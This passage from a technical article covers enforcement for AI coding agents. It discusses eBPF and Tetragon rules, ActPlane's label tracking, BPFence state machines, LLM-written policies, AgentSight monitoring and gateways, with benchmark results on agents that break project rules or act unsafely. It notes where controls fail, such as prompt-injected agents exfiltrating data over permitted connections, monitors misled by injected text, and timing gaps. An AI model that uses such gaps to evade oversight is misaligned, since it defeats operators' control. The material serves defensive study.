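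In the third week, the project gains a small web page, and a user asks the agent to run its JavaScript tests. The agent runs `node --test`. Node is in the container image, but the agent has never used it, so it isn't on the list. With the policy in enforcing mode, Bash can't start Node and prints "Operation not permitted". If the tests also need a package from a new server, the network rule blocks the download. The request is legitimate, but the agent can't complete it until the operator adds Node and, if needed, the server.

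Meanwhile, the list permits actions that could do serious damage. It includes Python, and a Python script can delete everything under `/workspace/` or send the source code to any repository that the Git server lets the agent write to. A coding agent can hardly work without a general-purpose interpreter, but a list of programs that includes one restricts very little.

The list is also limited to 32 exact paths, because each filter holds eight paths and this design needs one of a hook's five selectors for the refusal, leaving four for the list. An agent that uses the usual Linux tools freely could soon exceed that limit. Allowing everything under `/usr/bin/` avoids the limit but admits nearly every program in the image. In that case, removing unneeded programs from the image is the better restriction.

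#### Why changing prompts weaken the baseline

*AI Agent Sandboxing & Progressive Enforcement* (Hirschberg, 2026) recommends finding every agent in the cluster, observing each one, and then restricting the riskiest first. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells this kind of learning for agents. He estimates that most teams have a usable profile within 7 to 14 days, sooner for a support chatbot than for an agent that analyses data.

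According to the same article, two identical deployments of an agent can behave quite differently depending on what users ask. That is a good argument against guessing at rules, but also against relying on recorded events. If prompts determine what the agent does, two weeks of events mostly reflect the prompts users sent in that time. Hirschberg expects behaviour to drift and treats observation as permanent work, which helps with slow changes but not with a request that arrives for the first time.

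An operator can't try every function of an agent in advance, as they can with `inetd`, because the agent's model can write a new program for every task. The recording may also miss rare but important jobs, such as a quarterly release.

A baseline can also be too permissive. If the agent reads an access token during the recording, perhaps because of a prompt injection that nobody noticed, the learned rule permits that read from then on. And an attacker can stay within normal behaviour, as in Hirschberg's example of a prompt-injected agent that sends data out through a connection its network policy allows.

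Operators can estimate the first kind of error before enforcing anything by deriving the list from the first week's events and checking it against the second week's. The legitimate events that the list would have blocked are a sample of the blocks users would run into. If the number of these events stays high as the recording grows, the agent's work is too varied for a learned list.

Learning should work best where the language model has little influence on the behaviour. If the harness runs in a separate container from the model's commands, a learned list may suit it well, because the harness is an ordinary program with fixed code. An agent that produces the same report every night is another good candidate.

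#### Limits that hold for every task

An operator can set some rules without knowing which files or sites a task will need. No coding task should involve reading the pod's Kubernetes token, connecting to `docker.sock`, loading a kernel module or changing Tetragon's policies. The operator can usually also restrict the agent's writes to its workspace and temporary directories, and require its connections to go through a proxy.

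An action belongs in a fixed rule if the operator would refuse it even when a user asked for it. If the operator's answer would depend on the task, a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, and the decision is better left to the harness or a person. Node doesn't meet the criterion for blocking, because the operator had no objection to it and had just never seen the agent use it.

One repository in the ActPlane study has a fixed limit that applies to every prompt the agent could receive. Its instructions forbid deleting anything under a data directory, because the directory is a mounted cloud storage bucket and deleting a file there removes the stored original.

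### Rules written by a language model

A model can read the project's instructions and code, so it can fill in much of what the instructions leave out. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 607 policies from their repository study. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, each policy along with the repository and a reference for ActPlane's language. ActPlane's compiler checked the result, and the agent had one chance to correct a syntax error.

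All 607 policies compiled, two of them on the second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost $0.028 per policy, or about $17 in total. The study compares the per-policy cost with roughly $11 for an engineer to write a rule, which seems low if the engineer also has to test the rule.

ActPlane's simple rule language partly explains this result. The ban on deleting stored data consists mainly of the line `block unlink "/data/moltbot/**" if AGENT`. A Tetragon tracing policy must also specify a kernel function, the position and type of its argument, and an action that works at that hook. A model would probably make more mistakes with those, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Tetragon.

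#### Why a rule that compiles can be wrong

A compiler checks whether a rule is well formed, but not whether it matches the instruction. The API server and the kernel's verifier check a tracing policy in the same limited way.

For example, a model asked for a Tetragon version of the deletion rule might reasonably choose `security_inode_unlink` and list the prefix `/data/moltbot/`. This hook supplies only a `dentry`, whose path starts at the mount, so if the bucket is mounted at `/data/moltbot`, that part is missing from the path Tetragon reads. The policy would then load without an error but never match. The hook `security_path_unlink` would be a better choice because it also receives the full path of the parent directory.

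Models make similar mistakes when they write eBPF programs directly. *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, describes programs that passed the compiler and the verifier but behaved incorrectly. One mistake was ignoring IPv6, the newer form of internet address. Another was misreading port numbers, whose two bytes are ordered differently in network data than on most processors. A program that doesn't swap the bytes reads port 443 as 47873, so a rule about port 443 doesn't match traffic on that port.

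For the ActPlane translations, two models cross-checked all the rules and people reviewed 100, but the study gives no error rate for that review. In a more informative experiment in the same paper, a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, translated 38 of the policies, and Zheng and colleagues tested the rules on 190 simulated coding sessions. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 sessions that broke a policy, and some of the misses occurred because rules were too narrow. It also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that complied, 17 times because a rule was too broad.

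The researchers then showed the model what its rules had missed and let it revise them once, which raised detection to 94.7%. They reran only the sessions that had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the revised rules also blocked more legitimate work. That is a risk because the easy way to catch a missed case is to widen a rule, which can also cause false alarms.

#### Rules from the task description

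A model can also write new rules for each task, which would avoid relying on a baseline built from earlier prompts. Zheng and colleagues tried this on 361 workplace tasks from a safety benchmark. GPT-5.5 read only the task description and wrote the rules before the agent started. It produced rules for 303 tasks and none for the other 58, whose descriptions named nothing that the kernel could observe. The rules triggered in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without them.

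The model finishes the rules before the agent reads any web page or file, so a prompt injection in that material can't influence them. But the benchmark makes writing the rules easier than it would be in practice. Its tasks ask for something that requires an unsafe step, such as sending out credentials, so the task description often reveals what to forbid. In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the dangerous instruction appears later, in material the rule-writing model never saw.

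#### Kubernetes rules from logs

A model can also work from recorded behaviour instead of instructions. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to tighten permissions in Kubernetes. It collects logs of requests to the API server, network traffic between pods, and programs and files inside containers. It condenses these logs and passes them to a model in several steps, each building on the previous answer. The model then proposes configuration files, which a person reviews before applying them.

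KubeGuard writes RBAC roles, NetworkPolicies, and Deployments (which describe how Kubernetes should run a set of pods), not tracing policies. Sgan Cohen and colleagues tested it on two applications made up of many small services. They measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the output contains wrong entries or omits correct ones. With GPT-4o, KubeGuard scored 1.00 for creating roles and between 0.929 and 0.961 for tightening existing objects. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it scored 0.808 for tightening roles and 0.793 for creating NetworkPolicies.

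These results are strong for ordinary services, whose recorded behaviour is a fair guide to what they will do next. But for an agent, even a model that summarised the log perfectly would leave Node off its list.

The way KubeGuard condenses its logs might also make kernel rules harder to write. It groups events and lists all the values that occurred in each field, which reduces the text by up to 99.96%. Such a summary can show that an agent used Git and Python and contacted two servers without showing which program contacted which server. Writing a tracing policy that lets only Git reach the Git server would require that information.

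Logs can also help prevent a rule from breaking something. Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, had models repair 31 deliberate security faults in a test cluster for a fictional healthcare provider. A repair counted as correct only if it removed the fault and the affected services kept working. For the 25 faults whose repair depended on the state of the cluster, the models succeeded in 11.1% of trials when given only the fault report, and in 78.0% when also given live information about which services called each other and which data they used. The extra information made no difference for the other six faults.

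Shaikh's patches changed Kubernetes settings, not tracing policies, but a kernel rule can cut off a necessary service in the same way. A model asked to block an agent's outside connections may not know that the harness reaches the language model through a gateway at an outside address. The rule it writes would then block the connections as requested but also stop the agent from working.

#### Checking what the model wrote

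One remedy is to give the model less to write. Red Hat's *Eliminating the ‘Rego tax’* (2026) describes a prototype for Gatekeeper, a tool that checks objects when someone submits them to the Kubernetes API server. Engineers write and test a library of rule templates, and the model selects one and fills in details from the cluster. Red Hat warns that a model writing rules from scratch may produce valid code that misses real violations, for example by failing to check the containers that run before a pod's main one.

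The same division would suit Tetragon well. An engineer who knows the kernel could choose the right hook, argument type and action once for each kind of rule. A model could then supply the paths and addresses, which depend on the project, by reading the repository. For example, if the engineer had already set the hook to `security_path_unlink`, the model would only have to supply the directory.

Red Hat also recommends testing every generated rule against examples it should accept and examples it should reject. It then recommends only logging violations for one to two weeks, and a review by a security engineer. The examples should come from someone other than the model that wrote the rule, because a model that misunderstood the instruction is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

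Samdaliri and Yao propose PACE, a system in which a model writes firewall rules and a formal verifier checks them before eBPF enforces them. The verifier can catch a rule that breaks a stated requirement, but somebody still has to state the requirement correctly.

There appears to be no published evaluation of a tool that generates Tetragon policies for AI agents. ActPlane's tests used a simpler language, and KubeGuard and Shaikh's system produce other kinds of Kubernetes configuration. An operator who has a model draft a tracing policy therefore has no published error rate to rely on. The draft needs to be tried in a test pod, just as a hand-written rule does, and the agent it will restrict shouldn't approve it.

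## Rules about sequences of actions and flows of data

Some rules can't become Tetragon policies because no single event shows whether the agent has broken them. One example is a rule that data from `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and access keys, must not reach the network. A test program may need to read the file, and another program may need the network to download a package. A Tetragon policy can block the read or the connection, but it can't block a connection because of an earlier read. "Run the tests before committing" has the same problem, since the start of `git commit` looks identical whether or not the tests have run.

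Rules like these are stateful policies, whose verdict depends on earlier events as well as the current one. ActPlane's repository study found at least one such policy in 81% of projects. Tetragon keeps a little history, such as which processes descend from a given program, but an operator can't define a new condition such as "has read `.env`".

### Keeping a history in the kernel

In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, Letterio Galletta presents BPFence, a framework that compiles rules about sequences of actions into eBPF programs. The main example is an intruder who moves between machines over SSH. The intruder reads a private SSH key, connects to port 22 on another host and then starts a program. Many programs have good reasons to do one of these things, so the policy acts only when the same process does all three in order.

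A small state machine can track this:

| State of the process | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | It reads a private SSH key | Key read |
| Key read | It connects to port 22 | SSH used |
| SSH used | It tries to start a program | Violation, and the kernel kills the process |

Other events leave the state unchanged. A connection to port 22 doesn't count if the process makes it before reading a key.

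BPFence defines each policy in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. With K for reading a key, C for connecting to port 22 and E for starting a program, the policy is:

```
always not ( once( once(K) and C ) and E )
```

Here `once(X)` becomes true when X first happens and stays true. The inner `once(K)` must be true when the connection happens, which fixes the order of the first two steps.

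BPFence keeps the history in an eBPF map. The three kinds of event occur at different hooks, and BPFence generates one eBPF program for each. The programs share a map whose entries record, for each process, which conditions have come true:

1. The program on the file hook compares the path with the locations of SSH keys. If they match, it sets the process's "key read" entry to 1.
2. The program on the connection hook checks for port 22 and looks up "key read". If that entry is 1, it sets "SSH used" to 1.
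3. The program on the execution hook looks up "SSH used". If that entry is 1, it kills the process.

An entry never returns to 0 while the process is running. BPFence clears the entries when the process exits, because Linux reuses process IDs. The generated code has no loops, so the kernel's verifier can easily confirm that it finishes.

#### Which violations the kernel can prevent

BPFence's compiler also checks whether the kernel can carry out the response a policy specifies. It accepts a refusal or a kill only for events at LSM hooks, and it accepts only an alert for all other events. Galletta includes kprobes in the alert-only events, although Tetragon's `Override` works from a kprobe on a `security_` function.

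Some policies require an action within a time limit, for example that a process close every file within five seconds of opening it. A process violates such a policy by not acting in time, so there is no operation to refuse, and no eBPF program runs when the deadline passes. A daemon outside the kernel therefore has to look for expired deadlines and raise the alert.

This matters for agents because many project instructions are obligations, such as updating the documentation after changing the code. A rule can still enforce an obligation by tying it to a later action, for instance by blocking the commit until the agent has edited the documentation.

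#### What the proofs and measurements show

Galletta proves that the state machine detects every violation of the formula and raises no false alarms if it receives all the relevant events. For policies with deadlines, at least one event must also arrive after each deadline. The proofs do not show that the formula captures what the operator intended. For example, a deployment tool that reads a key, connects over SSH and then starts another program would match the example policy, even if its work was legitimate.

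The proofs also assume unlimited memory for open deadlines, whereas eBPF maps have a fixed size. When the map of deadlines is full, the kernel discards the least recently used entry, and BPFence may then miss a violation of that deadline. The daemon reduces this risk by refusing to start if the operator has allotted less space than the compiler calculated.

To measure the cost, Galletta ran a program on a laptop that opened and closed a file 100,000 times. Without BPFence, each pair of calls took 1,318 nanoseconds. The policies added the following:

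| Policy | Added time per pair of calls |
|---|---|
| 1 forbidden action | 240 ns |
| 20 forbidden actions | 295 ns |
| 1 remembered condition | 260 ns |
| 10 remembered conditions | 432 ns |
| Any number of targets, for a process outside the policy | 61 ns |

Each remembered condition adds about 19 ns, the time for one map lookup. Working out the file's path takes about 169 ns, and any rule that matches on paths has to do that, even if it uses no history. Remembering earlier events is therefore a small part of the total time.

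In a more realistic test, the web server nginx handled 5.5% fewer requests per second with a policy loaded (147,223 instead of 155,798). No request broke the policy, so the test measured the overhead of normal operation. Galletta cites a separate study that measured 9.79% overhead for Tetragon, but it used a different workload and machine, so the two figures don't show which tool is faster.

Galletta also tested seven policies, each with one program that imitated an attack and one that did something similar but harmless. One policy blocked a network connection after a process had read a sensitive file. BPFence responded correctly in all 14 cases. This shows that the policies work as designed, but programs written for the test give little evidence of how often the policies would interrupt an agent's ordinary work.

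#### Whose history counts

Unlike the SSH example, the `.env` rule requires a decision about whose earlier actions should count. BPFence can keep a separate history for each process or for each container, among other units.

Keeping a history for each process lets the rule catch a program that reads `.env` and then connects. BPFence also copies the history to child processes, so a child can't escape the rule by making the connection itself. But one process can write the data to a file that an unrelated process reads. The rule doesn't catch the second process, because that process never opened `.env`. Galletta lists tracking such flows as future work.

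Keeping a single history for the whole container lets the rule cover both processes, but the rule then blocks every connection from the container after the first read. If the harness runs in the same container, it can no longer reach the model, and the agent stops working.

Information-flow control is a middle course that labels a source of data and copies the label to each process or file the data may have reached.

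### ActPlane's rules

ActPlane, the rule engine that Zheng and colleagues built for agents, uses labels both for data and for the agent itself. An ActPlane rule has up to five parts:

- The *source* is a program, file or network address that gives a label to whatever matches it.
- The *target* is the operation that the rule concerns, such as starting a program or making a connection.
- The *effect* is `block`, `kill` or `notify`.
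- The *gate*, which is optional, is a condition that lifts the rule.
- The *reason* is a message for the model.

The rule about tests, for a project written in the programming language Go, looks like this (adapted from an example by Zheng and colleagues):

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"              # labels the agent's processes

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"                # effect and target
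  if AGENT                                # only for labelled processes
  unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0   # gate: the tests have passed
  since write "**/*.go"                   # and no source file has changed
  because "Run the tests, then commit."   # message for the model
```

The gate opens when `go test` succeeds (exit code 0) and closes when a process writes to a Go source file. If the agent runs the tests, edits a file and then tries to commit, the gate is closed and ActPlane kills `git`. Without the `since` line, one successful test run would keep the gate open for the rest of the session.

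The rule checks that a test command succeeded, but not whether the tests cover the change, so passing one small package's tests would satisfy it. Having the Git server run the full test suite before accepting changes is a stronger check, although it reports failures to the agent later.

`block` uses an LSM hook to refuse the operation before it happens, and the agent can then try something else. `kill` ends the process after the operation. Here the operation is the start of `git`, so `git` shouldn't get as far as making the commit. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the model a message. In the rules that GPT-5.5 wrote for the 607 policies in the repository study, 66% of clauses used `notify`, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`. Most of the clauses therefore remind the agent of an instruction without enforcing it.

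Like any eBPF program on an LSM hook, `block` needs `bpf` in the kernel's list of active security modules. ActPlane's code documentation includes a function that checks for it.

The kernel handles only compact tables of rules and reports each matching rule's number. A program outside the kernel uses the number to look up the reason and writes it to a file. The harness can then tell the model which instruction it broke and how to comply, instead of leaving it with only "Operation not permitted".

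### How labels follow data

ActPlane stores the labels of each process, file and network address as a 64-bit number, with one bit for each label. When data may have moved from one of these to another, ActPlane combines their two numbers with a bitwise OR, which sets every bit that is set in either number and takes a single processor instruction.

| Event | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| A process creates a child (`fork`) | The child receives a copy of the parent's labels |
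| A process starts a program (`exec`) | The process keeps its labels and gains any that a source gives to that program |
| A process reads a file | The process gains the file's labels |
| A process writes to a file | The file gains the process's labels |

The following rule expresses the instruction about `.env`:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"

rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "*"
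  if SECRET
  because "This process may hold data from .env."
```

Suppose the first bit from the right stands for `AGENT` and the second for `SECRET`. A coding agent runs a Python script that reads `.env` and then starts `curl`:

1. The harness, whose labels are `01`, starts the script. The script's process inherits `01`.
2. The script reads `.env`, which has the labels `10`. Combining the two gives `11`, so the script now carries both labels.
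3. The script creates a child process, which receives a copy of `11`. The child starts `curl` and keeps its labels.
4. `curl` tries to connect to an outside server. The eBPF program on the connection hook finds the `SECRET` bit set and returns an error before the connection opens.
5. ActPlane records the reason, and the harness passes it to the model.

`curl` never opened `.env`, so a rule that checked only `curl`'s own actions would have allowed the connection. The labels also track data passed between programs through files, which a history for each process misses. If the script had written the password to a file in `/tmp`, that file would carry `11`, and any program that later read it would also gain `SECRET`.

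A check on `connect` applies when a connection opens and doesn't cover data sent over an existing one. A rule to protect secrets should therefore cover sending too. BPFence provides a template that forbids a process from sending data to a chosen destination after it has read a sensitive file.

#### Over-labelling

ActPlane labels whole processes and files, so it can't track which part of a file came from where. This has much less overhead than following individual bytes, but labels spread further than the data does and never disappear by themselves.

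For example, a test program might read `.env` to find the address of a test database and then write a log. If the agent uses a script to turn the log into a note in the project's documentation, the note carries the `SECRET` label. When `git` reads the note for the next commit, it gains the label and passes the label to the files that store the project's history. When the agent later tries to push, `git` reads those files and ActPlane blocks the connection, although the commit contains no password. Every later push may be blocked for the same reason.

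The harness can run into this problem even sooner, because if the agent prints `.env`, the harness collects the text and puts it in the model's next input. A label that followed the text would then stop the harness from opening a new connection to the model. The operator could exempt the model's address, but then the password would go to the company that runs the model. The operator can avoid this choice by keeping only low-value test credentials in files that the agent can read.

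Removing a label safely requires a trusted decision, which security researchers call declassification. ActPlane's language lets a rule name a program that may remove a label, such as one that strips passwords from a log. None of the rules for the 607 policies used this feature. Zheng and colleagues explain that over-labelling arises in long sessions, which their data doesn't include, so their results don't show how often over-labelling would block legitimate work.

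They also suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. This seems to conflict with their description of `fork`, which copies the parent's labels to the child. If a new process started without labels, the child in the example above could connect. Operators should test this before relying on ActPlane to protect a secret.

The 64 bits also limit how precise the labels can be. In a large project, several sensitive files have to share a label, so a rule meant for one file also applies to data from the others.

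### Rules that an agent adds for itself

ActPlane is designed for the agent to write many of its own rules, because the agent has already read the project and knows, for example, which command runs the tests. The agent can add restrictions but not remove any, which reconciles this design with the principle that an agent mustn't edit the policies that restrict it.

Each group of processes belongs to a domain, which has its own set of rules. A domain's policy consists of all its parent's rules plus its own:

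```
policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)
```

An operator might load a rule in the top domain that forbids deleting anything under a data directory. The agent might then start a sub-agent to handle part of the task and add a rule that lets the sub-agent write only to `docs/`. The sub-agent has to obey both rules. It can restrict itself further, but it can't loosen these two.

The agent submits a new rule in compiled form, and an eBPF program in the kernel checks it. The program rejects any change that would remove an inherited rule, alter its effect or clear an inherited label. It must also prevent the agent from loosening inherited rules indirectly. An operator's rule may exempt processes with a certain label, so the agent must not be able to give that label to its own scripts.

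The protection a rule gives depends on when it was loaded. Zheng and colleagues treat every rule loaded before the agent starts as binding, whether a person or another model wrote it. Rules that the agent adds later only help it comply with its instructions. If a prompt injection takes control of the agent, it might not add any rules, but the operator's rules remain in force.

Zheng and colleagues exclude the compiler from the components that must be trusted, arguing that its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too generous, because the same compiler translates the operator's rules before the agent starts. Galletta treats BPFence's compiler as a trusted component.

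A new rule added at run time reaches the kernel in 26 microseconds on average. However, Zheng and colleagues leave run-time support for further hooks and time-based gates to future work, so an operator who wants a rule like `tests-before-commit` should load it before the agent starts.

### Tests of compliance

The experiment with 190 simulated coding sessions also compared ActPlane with other ways of making agents follow project instructions. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, with 38 rules, 18 of which depend on several events. GPT-5.5, which had no information about the systems being tested, wrote two sessions that followed each rule and three that broke it. In one of the three, the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call. In the other two, a program that the agent had started carried out the forbidden action.

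The researchers replayed the sessions and let an agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B continue for up to five steps, to see whether it corrected itself. They compared ActPlane with three systems that work on tool calls. One uses a language model to check each call, another matches calls against text patterns, and the third, FIDES, attaches labels to the data that passes through tools. They also ran ActPlane without its explanations.

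An outcome was correct if a system let a compliant session proceed, or if it intervened in a violation and the agent then tried to comply:

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Wrong interventions (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Language-model filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
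| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 sessions complied anyway. The three systems that work on tool calls scored only slightly higher. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations and much worse on indirect ones. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, so the benchmark favours a system that works below the tool calls, and ActPlane's lead would shrink in a sample with a higher proportion of direct violations.

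#### What the explanations change

Both versions of ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations. The agent then complied in 97.7% of the detected cases when it received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when it received only an error.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A language model judged each session and was instructed to count a violation as correctly handled if the agent received a visible message identifying it. A violation can therefore count as handled even when a `notify` rule let the forbidden action go ahead. Without explanations, `notify` has no effect on the agent. The 86 successes thus measure how often the agent learned of a violation and could respond to it, and probably overstate how often ActPlane prevented the action.

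The same scoring may explain why wrong interventions fell from 18 to 1 when the researchers removed the explanations. The judge counts any unjustified warning as an error, so an overly broad `notify` rule adds no errors if its warnings aren't delivered. The remaining rules were rarely broad enough to block a legitimate action.

Which version is better depends on how often agents break rules. In the benchmark, 60% of sessions contain a violation. If only 10% did, the same error rates would give 76% correct outcomes with explanations and 91% without. Fewer false alarms would then outweigh the missed violations, unless those violations were serious. An operator could use `block` or `kill` for the few rules that matter most, and check the `notify` rules for false alarms before switching them on.

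The judge was the same model as the agent it assessed, which could bias the results. Zheng and colleagues checked the cases the judge marked as doubtful and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with its decision in every one. They also repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model as both agent and judge, and ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%. These checks make a large error by the judge less likely, but both experiments used the same sessions and scoring rules.

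### Tests of safety and coding

A second experiment, in which GPT-5.5 wrote rules from task descriptions, used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark by other researchers. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the 361 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those 106 tasks, or 74%.

The other 28 cases fall into three groups. In some, the harm was in a message, which left no trace in the operating system that a rule could match. In others, the agent wrote harmful text to a file that it was allowed to write. The rest involved actions in another service, such as a change to a database, which the hooks on the agent's own system calls didn't cover.

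The 74% is probably an upper estimate for prompt injection, where the task description gives no hint of the danger. The rules also interfered in about 40 tasks that the agent had completed safely without them. For an agent that rarely does anything unsafe, such interruptions could outnumber the harmful actions that ActPlane prevents.

In a third experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether enforcement hinders programming. They used the 21 tasks in the OctoBench coding benchmark that included at least one requirement the kernel could check. With ActPlane, the score for implementation and testing rose by 9.7 percentage points and the score for following the user's request by 9.9. The score for compliance, which ActPlane is meant to improve, rose by only 2.8 points. With so few tasks, the differences may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the rules made the agent worse at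 programming.

### The cost of following labels

ActPlane slows a machine slightly, even when no rule matches. Zheng and colleagues replayed a recorded agent session with 68 tool calls and also compiled the Linux kernel, a much heavier job. With 32 rules loaded, the agent session took 1.9% longer and the compilation 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

Opening a file shows the largest relative increase, because ActPlane has to compare each path with the rules:

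| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.58 µs | 1.24 µs | 6.92 µs | 13.40 µs |
| Write to a file | 0.27 µs | 0.78 µs | 0.79 µs | 0.84 µs |
| Connect to a server | 0.58 µs | 0.61 µs | 1.98 µs | 3.17 µs |
| Create a process | 48.94 µs | 52.06 µs | 74.05 µs | 69.33 µs |
| Start a program | 248.30 µs | 263.95 µs | 314.86 µs | 317.03 µs |

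With 100 rules, a build that opens 100,000 files would spend about 1.3 extra seconds opening them. An agent's user would hardly notice this, since a single response from the model takes 2 to 10 seconds. A server that opens many small files all day would be affected more, so it makes sense to limit such rules to the agents' processes or to separate nodes.

ActPlane supports up to 128 rules at once, which is more than enough for one agent on one project, since the largest project in the repository study had 66 policies. A shared node could come close to the limit, because every agent, and every sub-agent with its own rules, may add to the total.

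## What kernel rules miss and which other controls cover it

A better kernel rule would have caught few of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed, since the agent performed no operation that a rule could reasonably forbid. Operators need other controls for such cases, and Narasimha's framework arranges them in seven layers:

| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | A separate account for each agent, with short-lived credentials |
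| 2. Authorisation and admission | RBAC, and checks on the content of each change to the cluster |
| 3. Execution isolation | gVisor or Kata for code that a model has written |
| 4. Network | No outgoing connections except to listed destinations |
| 5. Tool mediation | A gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments |
| 6. Data and secrets | Credentials that stay with the tools and never reach the model |
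| 7. Runtime detection | Tetragon, similar tools and analysis of the API server's logs |

Human approval and budgets apply across all seven layers. Narasimha rates each layer against ten threats. Runtime detection is a primary defence against only two of them, malicious generated code and runaway actions. The runaway example relies on API server logs, not Tetragon. These ratings are Narasimha's judgement, and the framework includes no measurements.

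### The kernel records actions without their purpose

An upload to an outside server produces the same kernel events whether the user asked for it or a web page planted the instruction. AgentSight, the monitoring tool that exposed the `/etc/passwd` upload, adds the missing context by recording the agent's conversation with its model. Zheng and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Uprobes on `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, copy the prompts and responses while they are unencrypted. Models often send a response in pieces, so AgentSight's daemon reassembles it.
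2. Other eBPF programs record program starts, file opens and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
3. The daemon links each response to the events it probably caused. It looks for events from the agent's process tree, within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, with arguments that also appear in the response, such as a file name or web address.
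4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Suppose a response contains a `curl` command, and a child of the harness runs `curl` with the same address 200 milliseconds later. The timing, address and process tree all match, so the link is strong. If a script instead runs for ten minutes before it connects, the time window has passed and the address may never have appeared in a response. The process tree still links the connection to the agent, but not to a particular instruction.

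The method depends on finding the right encryption functions, so an agent with its own built-in copy of the library needs separate probes. The recorded prompts may also contain secrets, and the operator has to protect the record as carefully as the original data. The second model reads text that an attacker may have written, so a prompt injection could mislead it too. If it flags an agent, the operator has good reason to investigate, but a clean verdict is a poor reason to trust the agent.

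AgentSight can also reveal problems that involve no forbidden action. In one test, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments. AgentSight flagged the unusual use of resources, and the second model identified the loop. In another test, six coding agents worked on one repository, and the 3,153 merged events showed them waiting for each other's file locks. Each test is a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model raises false alarms in ordinary sessions.

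They measured the overhead with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. A model's response time can easily vary by a second between runs, so the 4.9% may be mostly chance. The compilation figure is probably the most reliable of the three.

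AgentSight doesn't block anything. The second model runs in the background, so an upload could finish before the model returns a result. Alongside Tetragon, AgentSight is mainly useful for explaining why a kernel rule matched and suggesting what a new rule should cover. A control that checks an action's purpose before the action happens has to run where the request is still readable, in the harness or at a gateway.

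### A permitted connection can carry harm

An agent needs to reach its model and its tools, so the kernel rules have to permit those connections. If the agent asks a tool to run three copies of a service and later asks it to run none, the second request takes the service offline. Both requests travel over an encrypted connection to the same address, so a rule on connections can't allow one and block the other.

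#### Limiting destinations by name

Narasimha starts by blocking all traffic to and from the agent's pod. A network policy then permits DNS lookups, the gateway and the host name of one model service. The example uses Cilium, the networking software from the project that also develops Tetragon:

```yaml
  egress:
  - toFQDNs:                     # destination by host name
    - matchName: "bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com"
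    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

Cilium reads the replies to the pod's DNS lookups and permits connections to the addresses the listed name currently resolves to. This removes the main weakness of a Tetragon rule on `tcp_connect`, which is that the operator has to maintain a list of addresses.

The published policy lets the pod look up any domain name. A lookup can carry data to whoever runs the domain, so the operator should also restrict lookups to the permitted names.

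Cloud services differ in their support for network rules based on host names. According to Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service (GKE) has its own resource for these rules, with a limit of 50 addresses per name. Microsoft's service (AKS) offers them in a paid add-on that may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod. The standard network plug-in on Amazon's EKS doesn't support them, so the operator has to install Cilium or route traffic through a proxy.

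A rule that allows only the correct hostname can still be too broad, because all customers of a cloud service in a region may share that hostname. Google's VPC Service Controls add a perimeter around Google's services that restricts where data can go, even when the caller has valid credentials.

The kernel rules still allow connections to the model's address, and the agent sends everything in its context there. Narasimha therefore keeps secrets out of the context. Tools hold the passwords and access keys, use them on the agent's behalf and return only the results. Tools that read logs remove tokens and personal data before returning the contents. This works well for credentials, which the model rarely needs to read, but it can't protect a customer record that the agent has to read to do its job. To protect such records, the operator has to rely on the contract with the model's provider or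 host the model.

#### Checking what a tool is asked to do

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call them. For each call, the gateway in Narasimha's design identifies the agent and the user, then sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine. The published rules give these results for an agent that is responsible for the namespace `prod-payments`:

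| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read logs in `prod-payments` | Allow |
| Read logs in a namespace outside the agent's scope | Refuse |
| Open a pull request in an approved repository | Allow |
| Restart a service in `prod-payments` | Ask a person |
| Scale a service to zero | Refuse |

When a person approves a tool call, the gateway sets an expiry time for the approval and ties it to a fingerprint of the tool and its arguments. An agent with approval to restart one service therefore can't use that approval to restart another.

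The gateway can also replace the agent's credentials with a token that identifies both the agent and the user. A tool then allows only actions that both are permitted to take. Without this, a user with few permissions could ask an agent with more permissions to do something the user isn't allowed to do.

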